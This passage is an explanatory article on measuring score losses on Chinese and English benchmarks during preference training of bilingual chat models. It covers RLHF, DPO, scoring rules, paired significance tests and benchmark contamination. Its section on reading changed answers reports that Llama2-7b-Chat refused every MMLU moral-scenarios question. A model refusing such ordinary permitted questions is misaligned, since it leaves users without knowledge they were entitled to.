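# Losses on Chinese and English benchmarks during preference training of bilingual language models

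## Bilingual chat models, preference training and the four benchmarks

A bilingual chat model is a language model trained on large amounts of Chinese and English text to serve users of both languages. The last stage of its training, preference training, moves the model towards answers that people like better. It usually does this well, but some teams have found that it also lowers the model's scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The usual tests are four public benchmarks. C-Eval and CMMLU are exams in Chinese, MMLU is a similar exam in English, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems in English.

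### From base model to chat model

ChatGLM, an assistant from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is a useful example because *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes its preference training in detail. The developers first pretrained the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of multilingual text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as organic chemistry or Tang poetry comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

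In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a range of instructions, and the base model trains on them with the same next-token loss. The SFT model behaves like an assistant, though often a mediocre one. Improving it with more SFT gets expensive because someone has to write each answer. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so preference training uses judgments of answers instead.

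Zhipu's annotators each got a prompt and two answers and chose the better one, looking at helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness covered accuracy and logical consistency as well as fluency, and an answer that slipped between Chinese and English without reason counted as less helpful. The team gathered 221,866 such comparisons, with answers averaging about 268 tokens. It then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number standing for human preference. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model and trains on this loss:

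$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with adjustable weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13.

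Errors in the human judgments carry over into the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Annotators also tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, so Hou and colleagues grouped their pairs by difference in length and, within each group, balanced the cases where the longer answer won against those where it lost. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a single score, such as 3, has no fixed meaning. For ChatGLM, typical scores varied widely between kinds of task, so during the next stage the team subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score.

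That next stage can use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model, starting from the SFT weights, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them. PPO then adjusts the weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats. The quantity it maximizes is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

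$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model, which stays frozen, gives the same answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to give some answer, the logarithm is 2.3 and the reward for that answer falls by $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The penalty is mainly meant to keep the model near the kinds of answers that the reward model scores reliably. Far from those answers, a high score may reflect a reward model error more than a good answer.

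PPO is laborious. For a ChatGLM model with 32 billion weights, Hou and colleagues put the requirement at eight or more servers, each with eight A100 processors, for two to three days. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as PPO, a high reward with a KL penalty, and from a known result about it. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

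$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model to stay close to, normally the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward. Let $h(x,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, $\pi^*$ over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward is then $\beta h(x,y)$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and one can put that into the reward-model loss. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, $h$ becomes $h_\theta$, and what remains is

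$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

All the other symbols keep their meanings. Training now looks like SFT with pairs. The model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it changes most on pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round. It matters for lost abilities that the loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less probable. This can happen when the rejected answer's probability drops further, because the loss falls whenever the gap between the two logarithms widens.

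Zhipu used both methods on ChatGLM. The resulting models won on average 15% more often against the SFT version in Chinese tests of answer quality, which both methods are meant to improve. None of the formulas has a term for accuracy, so it affects training only to the extent that annotators noticed it in the answers they compared. The KL penalty covers only the prompts in the training set, so a model can stay close to its SFT version on everyday requests and still answer exam questions differently.

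### Alignment tax and forgetting

For a chat model, "alignment tax" means the fall in a capability score from just before preference training to just after it. The phrase is older than this use and was at first much broader. The earliest example in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list on EA Forum's *alignment tax* page includes a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the extra development time that aligning an advanced AI would need. The definition in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry is still broad, covering developers' time and extra computing as well as lost performance.

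Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the term to measurements on language models. Their intervention, far milder than preference training, was to put a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each question. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a language-modelling test, it slightly lowered scores for models of every size. Changes to the formatting of the Lambada questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did, an early sign that such tests can easily measure something other than ability.

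InstructGPT made the term common among people who train chat models in 2022. Its findings are now dated because they concern GPT-3, a model from 2020, but researchers still compare later results with them. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with SFT, reward modelling and PPO. Annotators strongly preferred the resulting models, and even liked a version with 1.3 billion weights better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Yet the PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into PPO reduced these losses, but the models still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

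That result is of limited use to a bilingual team for two reasons. First, it compares GPT-3 with the finished model, so it includes any effect of SFT as well as that of preference training. Second, more than 96% of the training data was in English. Only one of the four tests, French-to-English translation, involved a second language. Its score also fell, which is suggestive but isn't evidence about Chinese.

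The usual explanation for such losses is catastrophic forgetting, a technical term that does not imply a collapse. A neural network keeps all its abilities in one shared set of weights, and each training step changes those weights to reduce the loss on the current data, regardless of the effect on other abilities. If the data exercise an ability regularly, any damage to it raises the loss and later steps repair it; otherwise the damage stays. A preference dataset full of travel plans and polite emails therefore does little to protect, say, knowledge of Chinese tax accounting rules. Hou and colleagues name forgetting as a hazard of their own pipeline and add a constraint against it.

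A lower score can also reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. For instance, the model may discuss all four options of a multiple-choice question without choosing one. Whether this lowers the score depends on how the test works.

### What the four benchmarks contain

MMLU is the oldest of the four benchmarks. Students collected its exam and practice questions from freely available sources (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Two Chinese counterparts modeled on it are *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), whose questions come mostly from mock exams, and *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) paid people to write original grade-school math problems.

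| Benchmark | Language | Questions | Content | Answer | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 15,908, of which 14,079 in the test set | 57 subjects, elementary to professional | One of four options | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| C-Eval | Chinese | 13,948, of which 12,342 in the test set | 52 subjects, middle school to professional | One of four options | Huang and colleagues |
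| CMMLU | Chinese | 11,528, with five per subject set aside as examples | 67 subjects, elementary to professional | One of four options | Li and colleagues |
| GSM8K | English | About 8,500, of which about 1,000 in the test set | Word problems of two to eight steps | A worked solution ending in a number | Cobbe and colleagues |

A C-Eval question from college economics asks what happens as the Lorenz curve, a graph of a society's income distribution, bends further towards the horizontal axis. The four options combine a larger or smaller Gini coefficient with more or less equal incomes. The correct answer is a larger coefficient and less equal incomes. Random guessing scores 25% on any of the three exams.

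All three report accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, but they determine the model's choice in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues end the prompt with the word "Answer:" and take the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as the next token. Li and colleagues do the same for models whose weights they can run. For commercial models, they let the model write freely and use pattern-matching rules to find a letter in the text. Huang and colleagues use such rules for C-Eval. A chatty model can lose marks under pattern matching if the rules fail to find its choice, but not under the next-token method, which doesn't require it to write an answer.

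Scores also depend on the number of worked examples in the prompt. In a five-shot test the model gets five solved questions before the real one, and in a zero-shot test it gets none. Li and colleagues found that examples help base models on CMMLU but do not help models that have been through SFT or RLHF. The answers to C-Eval's test questions are private, so a team must either submit its predictions to a website or use a validation set of 1,346 questions with public answers. The choice of set can change the same model's score by several points. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that Chinese-Mixtral, a version of the Mixtral model adapted to Chinese, scored 54.2 on the validation set and 49.1 on the test set, both five-shot, and 43.1 on the test set zero-shot. After instruction tuning, its test scores were 50.0 zero-shot and 51.5 five-shot. The gap between them had shrunk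 from six points to one and a half, so part of the zero-shot gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

C-Eval and CMMLU test knowledge of China as well as the Chinese language, and neither is a translation of MMLU. A larger fall on them than on MMLU therefore does not necessarily show damage to the model's Chinese. C-Eval's subjects include modern Chinese history, Mao Zedong Thought and the qualifying exams for Chinese lawyers and tour guides. In CMMLU, 16 of the 67 subjects are specific to China, including driving rules and food culture. MMLU is slanted towards the United States, with questions from the American medical licensing exam and a subject called US Foreign Policy.

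In the 2023 CMMLU scores, GPT-4 led Baichuan2-13B, a much smaller Chinese-oriented model, by about 17 points in science and engineering (65.2 to 48.4) but by less than three in the China-specific subjects (66.1 to 63.5). A change in a model's CMMLU average can therefore reflect a change in its ability to read Chinese, its reasoning or its knowledge of China, and only the scores by subject can help to separate these.

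GSM8K has no Chinese counterpart among the four benchmarks, so a lower score on it cannot by itself show whether mathematical performance fell more in one language. In one of its problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Scoring depends only on the final number, so an answer of 6 gets full credit even if the reasoning is wrong, while a slip at the end of a sound argument loses all credit. In their baseline tests, Cobbe and colleagues gave the model one attempt per problem and always chose its most probable next token. In their main method, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one ranked highest by a second model trained to judge solutions.

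When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer without writing out the steps, its GSM8K score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Preference training that makes a model terse could plausibly lower its score in the same way, even if its arithmetic is no worse. Each problem is worth about a tenth of a point, so chance alone can shift the score noticeably.

### Where current models score

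The paper that introduced MMLU reported a score of 43.9% for GPT-3 and estimated that experts in each field would reach 89.8%. GPT-4 passed 86% in 2023 (*GIM*, 2026), and by the summer of 2026 scores above 90% were routine for frontier models (*Response drift across frontier large language models*, 2026). Some developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Chinese developers have also moved on to harder tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the model with its rivals on academic knowledge using MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, along with GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very difficult expert questions.

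C-Eval scores have also risen. Of the 11 models that Huang and colleagues tested for their 2023 paper, only GPT-4 passed 60%, with 66.4%. The highest score on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* list in November 2026 was 92.8%, for DeepSeek R1 Zero, a model from early 2025. Scores of 2026 models on CMMLU and GSM8K are harder to find. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates benchmarks on a saturation index, which approaches 1 as the differences between the best models shrink to measurement noise. MATH-500, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, is rated 0.92, which is good enough evidence that GSM8K is saturated too. CMMLU is so similar to C-Eval in form and content that it probably leaves the best models little more room to improve than C-Eval does.

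Saturation makes a benchmark less useful for ranking the best models, but it does less harm when a model is compared with its own earlier version to see whether something broke. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly allows that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. If a model scores 92 on C-Eval before preference training and 87 after it, the ceiling does not explain the five-point drop. Software engineers call this kind of test a regression check, and that is now the main use of all four benchmarks for a strong model. For a smaller model that starts at 60, they can still measure improvement as well as losses.

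A model that scores near the maximum on GSM8K may lose much of its mathematical skill before its score falls, so an unchanged score is weak evidence about its ability on harder problems. Contamination, the presence of test questions in pretraining text, also makes score changes harder to interpret. All of CMMLU's questions and answers are public, and a model that memorized some of them could lose marks in preference training by forgetting only those answers while keeping its broader knowledge of the subject.

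## How to measure a loss between two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights during training. To measure an alignment tax, a team runs the same test on a checkpoint from just before preference training and one from after it, then subtracts one score from the other. But a difference of several points can also come from choosing the wrong pair of checkpoints, a prompt that suits one of them better, a faulty rule for extracting answers from the model's output, or chance.

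### Choosing the pair

The earlier checkpoint should be the SFT model from which preference training started, because an SFT model from another run differs in ways unrelated to preferences. A team that runs several rounds of SFT and preference training needs one pair of checkpoints per round. Both checkpoints should also run at the same numerical precision, because storing weights with fewer bits lowers accuracy by itself. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with four-bit weights scored 1.7 points lower than the original over six benchmarks.

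Published evaluations often compare the base model with the finished chat model, as the InstructGPT paper did, but SFT can also raise or lower a score. If SFT adds four points and preference training then removes three, this comparison shows a gain of one point.

A model's label can also make it unclear which training stage is being measured. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives benchmark scores for Alibaba's bilingual chat models under just the name Qwen-Chat, although the team had trained both SFT and RLHF versions. A remark in the introduction suggests that the scores belong to the SFT models. If so, subtracting the base model's scores from them measures the effect of SFT, not preference training.

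### Prompts, examples and token limits

Bai and colleagues tested Qwen-Chat with and without worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the score without examples, followed by the score with five examples for the two exams or eight for GSM8K.

| Qwen-Chat model | MMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 42.4 / 43.9 | 50.7 / 50.3 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| 7B | 55.8 / 57.0 | 59.7 / 59.3 | 50.3 / 54.1 |
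| 14B | 64.6 / 66.5 | 69.8 / 71.7 | 60.1 / 59.3 |

Adding five examples to the prompt raises the 14B model's C-Eval score by about two points, while adding eight lowers the 1.8B chat model's GSM8K score from 27.8 to 19.5. The team had deliberately kept data in the style of prompt templates out of SFT, which may be why a prompt full of solved problems lowered the smallest model's score. The number of examples can also determine whether a loss appears at all. The 1.8B base model scored 21.2 on GSM8K with eight examples, so the chat model shows a small loss when tested with eight examples but a clear gain when tested with none.

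Newer models remain sensitive to prompts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares three prompts on a set of cybersecurity questions: one without examples, one with four, and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Across ten models, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 7 points, and the largest was 40.

Both checkpoints need identical prompts, with any examples in the same order. The SFT model and the preference-trained model normally share a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The main test should be a question inside that template, without examples, because it resembles what users send. A second run with examples is also worthwhile, because a loss that appears with both prompts is more likely to be real.

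The token limit, the maximum length of an answer, can strongly affect a benchmark score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and changed only this limit. At 256 tokens, 59% of the answers were cut off and the score was 51.6%. At 512 tokens, 3% were cut off and the score was 92.0%, and at 1,024 it reached 93.2%. With the model's reasoning mode switched on, a limit of 256 tokens left no room for a final answer, and the score was 8.4%. Preference training can easily lengthen answers, since annotators tend to like long ones. A limit that suited the SFT model may then cut off the preference-trained model's answers, and the lower score will look like a loss of mathematical skill.

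The program that runs the model has to stay the same as well. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs. The simplest way to make runs comparable during decoding is to always take the most probable next token. For a model that normally samples its answers, a team can instead draw several per question and average the results.

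### Option probabilities and written answers

A scoring rule marks each model output right or wrong. On GSM8K, the rule has to find the final numerical answer, and the score can depend heavily on how it does this. Verma applied three rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B answers. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.4%, taking the number after the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions gave 87.9%, and a looser rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

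On the multiple-choice exams, a team can score either the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D or the answer it writes. Letter probabilities work well for a base model, which will probably continue "Answer:" with a letter. A chat model may instead be more likely to begin with "Sure" or with a discussion of the question. The letters then share only a small part of the probability, and the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would write.

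Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared scoring by written answers with scoring by letter probabilities on MMLU. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two methods gave different answers to 51.4% of the questions, and the model scored 41.0% on written answers but 34.9% by letter probability. For Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, the answers differed on 10.2% of the questions, and the scores were almost equal. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 50.8% on written answers and 30.2% by letter probability. The written score was higher in all these tests, but in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% by letter probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Because the gap varies in both size and direction between models, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

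A chat model's main score should come from its written answers, since those are what users get. Letter probabilities are useful as a second measurement. If only the written score falls during preference training, the first causes to check are answer format and refusals. If only the letter-probability score falls, the model may simply have started opening its answers differently. A fall in both scores is stronger evidence of lost knowledge, though not proof.

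### Reading the changed answers

The best way to find out what changed between two checkpoints is to read their answers. The team needs to keep every output from both checkpoints and list the questions that only one answered correctly. It can then read both answers to each of those questions, or to a random sample of about a hundred if there are too many. The sample should include gains as well as losses, because scoring errors can produce either. Ideally, the reader does not know which checkpoint produced which answer.

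Some lost marks will be correct answers that the rule missed. Rules that look for set phrases are fragile. When Wang and colleagues sorted replies to opinion-survey questions, simple string matching identified the model's choice 55% of the time, while a small model trained for the job did so 99% of the time. Bilingual models add another difficulty because preference training can change the language of an answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists the patterns that its evaluation used to find a letter, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. None of them would catch the Chinese equivalent, 答案是B, though the evaluation also passed each reply to a language model, which could. A team that relies on patterns alone needs a set for each language. It should also count answers in the wrong language separately, even when its patterns catch them,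 because a correct answer may still be no use to the person who asked if it is in the wrong language.

Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so it failed the whole subject when scored on its written answers. The model had not necessarily lost any knowledge, but users could no longer get that knowledge from its answers. Safety training could plausibly have the same effect on C-Eval's politics and modern history subjects. Refusals should therefore count as errors in the overall score and also be reported separately.

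The remaining wrong answers are complete and readable, but even these may come from a new bias toward one letter or from a near-tie between options that now resolves differently. Repeating the question with the options in a different order helps to separate the cases. Wang and colleagues did this ten times per question. A model that picks the right option in nearly every order has kept the fact, while one that spreads its choices over all four probably has not.

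Auditing the answers marked wrong can change the measured loss. In an invented example, an SFT model gets 791 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions right and the preference-trained model gets 765, a fall from 60.0% to 58.0%. Only the SFT model got 78 of the questions right, and only the preference-trained model got another 52 right, which gives the net loss of 26. The team reads the preference-trained model's answers to the 78 questions and finds 15 that contain the right number but were marked wrong because the answer-extraction rule took a different number from a closing remark. After the team fixes the rule and rescores both checkpoints, there are 63 losses and 52 gains, and the fall shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8.

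Some of the answers that change between two checkpoints would also change if the same checkpoint were run twice. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The cause is rounding error, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. A team can measure its own rate by running the SFT checkpoint twice.

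### Standard errors and paired tests

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Across different sets of similar questions, a model's score falls within two standard errors of its true rate about 95% of the time. For a score of 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error is 1.35 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two scores near 60%, this is 1.9 points, so a fall of two points would be unremarkable.

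A small loss on C-Eval is harder to detect on the validation split, which has 1,346 questions, than on the test split, which has 12,342. If a score falls from 63.7 to 63.0, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points on the test split, so the fall is only slightly larger than one standard error. On the validation split the standard error is about 1.9 points, and a fall of 0.7 points is indistinguishable from no change.

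These figures treat the two scores as if they came from different exams. In fact both checkpoints answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test makes use of this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the earlier checkpoint got right and $c$ the number that only the later one did. The fall is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

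$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test of this kind in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to language models. If the checkpoints are equally good, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of at least $b$ losses among $b+c$ changed answers. In the invented example, 78 or more losses out of 130 changes would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time, which most researchers would call a significant fall. After the repair to the scoring rule, 63 losses out of 115 changes have a p-value of about 17%. The first result was statistically sound, but the faulty scoring rule made it wrong about the model.

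Kübler and colleagues could detect a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model this way, but they had 20,282 questions and were testing compressed models, which mostly answer like the originals. Preference training is likely to change more answers, and each change adds noise. The following table gives the smallest fall, in points, that would be significant in a one-sided paired test at the 5% level. It uses a normal approximation and the benchmark sizes given earlier.

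| Benchmark | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C-Eval, validation split | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C-Eval, test split | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| CMMLU | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

"Change" here means that an answer switches between right and wrong. A true drop of exactly the size in the table would be detected only half the time. A drop has to be about one and a half times that size to be detected 80% of the time.

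The answers to C-Eval's test split are private, so a team cannot count $b$ and $c$. But it can count the questions on which the two checkpoints chose different letters, and $b+c$ cannot exceed that number. If 1,500 of the 12,342 choices changed, the paired standard error is at most 0.31 points. The 0.7-point fall that looked like noise earlier is then more than two standard errors.

Readers who have only the two published scores can estimate the standard error of the difference with a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. For GSM8K at 60%, that is about 1.35 points, compared with 1.9 if the two scores are treated as independent. Two checkpoints from the same run are more alike than most pairs of models,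 so their paired standard error may well be smaller.

Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model's answers, which differ from one sample to the next. Averaging over several answers per question reduces only the second kind, which is usually larger. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by 11 points to count as different in an unpaired test. With pairing and averaging, a difference of 2 to 4 points was enough.

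Testing several benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results. The first, pooling all the questions, works best when scores fall a little on every benchmark. But GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so pooling could miss a loss in mathematics alone. For that case, they simulate how large the worst fall on any single benchmark would be by chance, and compare the worst observed fall with it. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and is between the other two in sensitivity. A difference between the falls in Chinese and English needs its own error estimate, which combines the errors of both.

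All these standard errors are still somewhat too small because they leave out, for instance, the choice of prompt and scoring rule. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A paired test on two checkpoints also doesn't show that the training recipe causes a loss, because another run with a different random seed might give a different result. Only repeated runs can show that, and few teams can afford them for a large model.

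### Sparrow and the claim of no loss

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, careful comparison of this kind. It compares DeepMind's chat model Sparrow on MMLU with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model it was trained from. Most of Sparrow's reinforcement learning had used a prompt containing a sample conversation, so a bare exam question would have been unlike most of its training inputs. The team therefore gave both models that prompt and presented each question as a user's turn. They also turned off Sparrow's web search, because it would have found many MMLU questions word for word.

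Over 14,041 questions they found no significant difference. They then used bootstrapping to put a 95% interval around the difference in each subject. Bootstrapping means repeatedly drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The intervals were too wide to tell the models apart in any subject, as expected with only about 246 MMLU questions per subject. At a score of 60%, an unpaired difference on that many questions is uncertain by almost nine points either way. Anyone who checks 57 subjects for significant falls should also expect to find about three by chance.

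With that many questions, the standard error of the difference in the overall score is at most 0.6 points, so a fall of much more than a point would probably have stood out, but a fall of half a point could have gone unnoticed. The comparison is between a prompted base model and the final model, so it measures the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning changed only the last 16 of the model's 80 layers, which may have limited any loss.

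A non-significant test is not enough to show that a model has no alignment tax, because a small enough benchmark will always produce one. A team should decide in advance how large a fall it would tolerate, say one point, and then show that the whole interval for the change in score lies above minus one point. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses bounds of this kind and also compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the method does not find differences where none exist.

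### Leaked questions

Test questions that leaked into pretraining raise the scores of both checkpoints, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. The model can forget memorized answers during preference training, which can look like lost knowledge, or retain them, which can hide any loss of skill.

C-Eval has leaked heavily, at least in its validation split. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched the web for the split's 1,346 questions and checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining. They found 45.8% of the questions there, most of them with the answer. Yi 6B, a bilingual model, scored 67% on the questions they did not find and 81% on those they found with answers. The gap was about seven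 points for Qwen 7B and about four for Baichuan2 7B. Llama-2 and Mistral, which were trained mainly on English, did little or no better on the leaked questions, which suggests that the other models had memorized them rather than that the questions were easier. Li, Guerin and Lin say people keep using this split because its answers are public, so evaluation platforms can score it themselves.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) goes further and calls C-Eval a memorization check. But it infers leakage from how close the best models' scores are to the maximum, and good models would also score near the maximum on a test that hadn't leaked.

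GSM8K may now be the worse case for some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four Chinese base models each received a few solved examples and a test question, then had to keep writing after answering it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their answers, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions and 6.9% of MMLU's. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1% of GSM8K's. Marking every leaked question wrong cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The reduced score is a lower bound on its ability, since it could presumably solve many of the leaked questions without having memorized them. But if a chat model built on such a base keeps its GSM8K score, that is very little evidence that it has kept its mathematical ability. The 20 benchmarks in the test did not include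 C-Eval or CMMLU.

Training on GSM8K's training questions is legitimate, but it makes results harder to interpret. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compares each model's next-token loss on the training questions, the test questions and a new set that GPT-4 wrote in the same style. For Qwen-7B the losses were 0.78, 1.33 and 1.20. The model had evidently seen the training questions, but its loss was higher on the test questions than on the new ones, so there is no sign that it had seen the test questions too. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern more weakly (1.14, 1.48 and 1.46), and Baichuan2-7B did not show it (1.48, 1.47 and 1.45). *ConStat* (2024) uses scores instead of losses to detect contamination. It found no significant sign that InternLM2 models had memorized particular questions, but it did find signs that two of them had an advantage specific to GSM8K.

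A new question set is the best way to check whether benchmark leakage explains a loss. If the score falls on GSM8K but not on new problems of the same difficulty, preference training has probably reduced little besides the model's familiarity with the benchmark. For C-Eval's validation split, a team can report the change separately for leaked and unleaked questions.

### Picking a checkpoint by its score

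Preference training produces a series of checkpoints, and teams often test them all and keep the best. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance moves each one's GSM8K score by about 0.8 points around the same level. The best of the ten will on average score 1.2 points above that level, so a team that reports this score will understate any loss by 1.2 points on average. Selection can also exaggerate a loss. If the team picked its SFT checkpoint for a high GSM8K score, part of that score was luck, and the next checkpoint will tend to score lower even if preference training caused no loss.

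A team can avoid this problem by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting results on another. For C-Eval, it can choose on the validation split and report on the test split. For GSM8K, it can hold back some of the thousands of training problems to choose on. For CMMLU, it can randomly split each subject's questions in half. A team can also average results over several checkpoints. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks and found a difference of 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint, and 3.5 after averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints.

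### What to publish

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the difference between two models with its paired standard error and the correlation between their scores. For a loss during preference training, the counts of lost and gained answers serve the same purpose and are easier to check. The entries below continue the invented GSM8K example, using the repaired scoring rule. A team would fill in one column like this for each benchmark.

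| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
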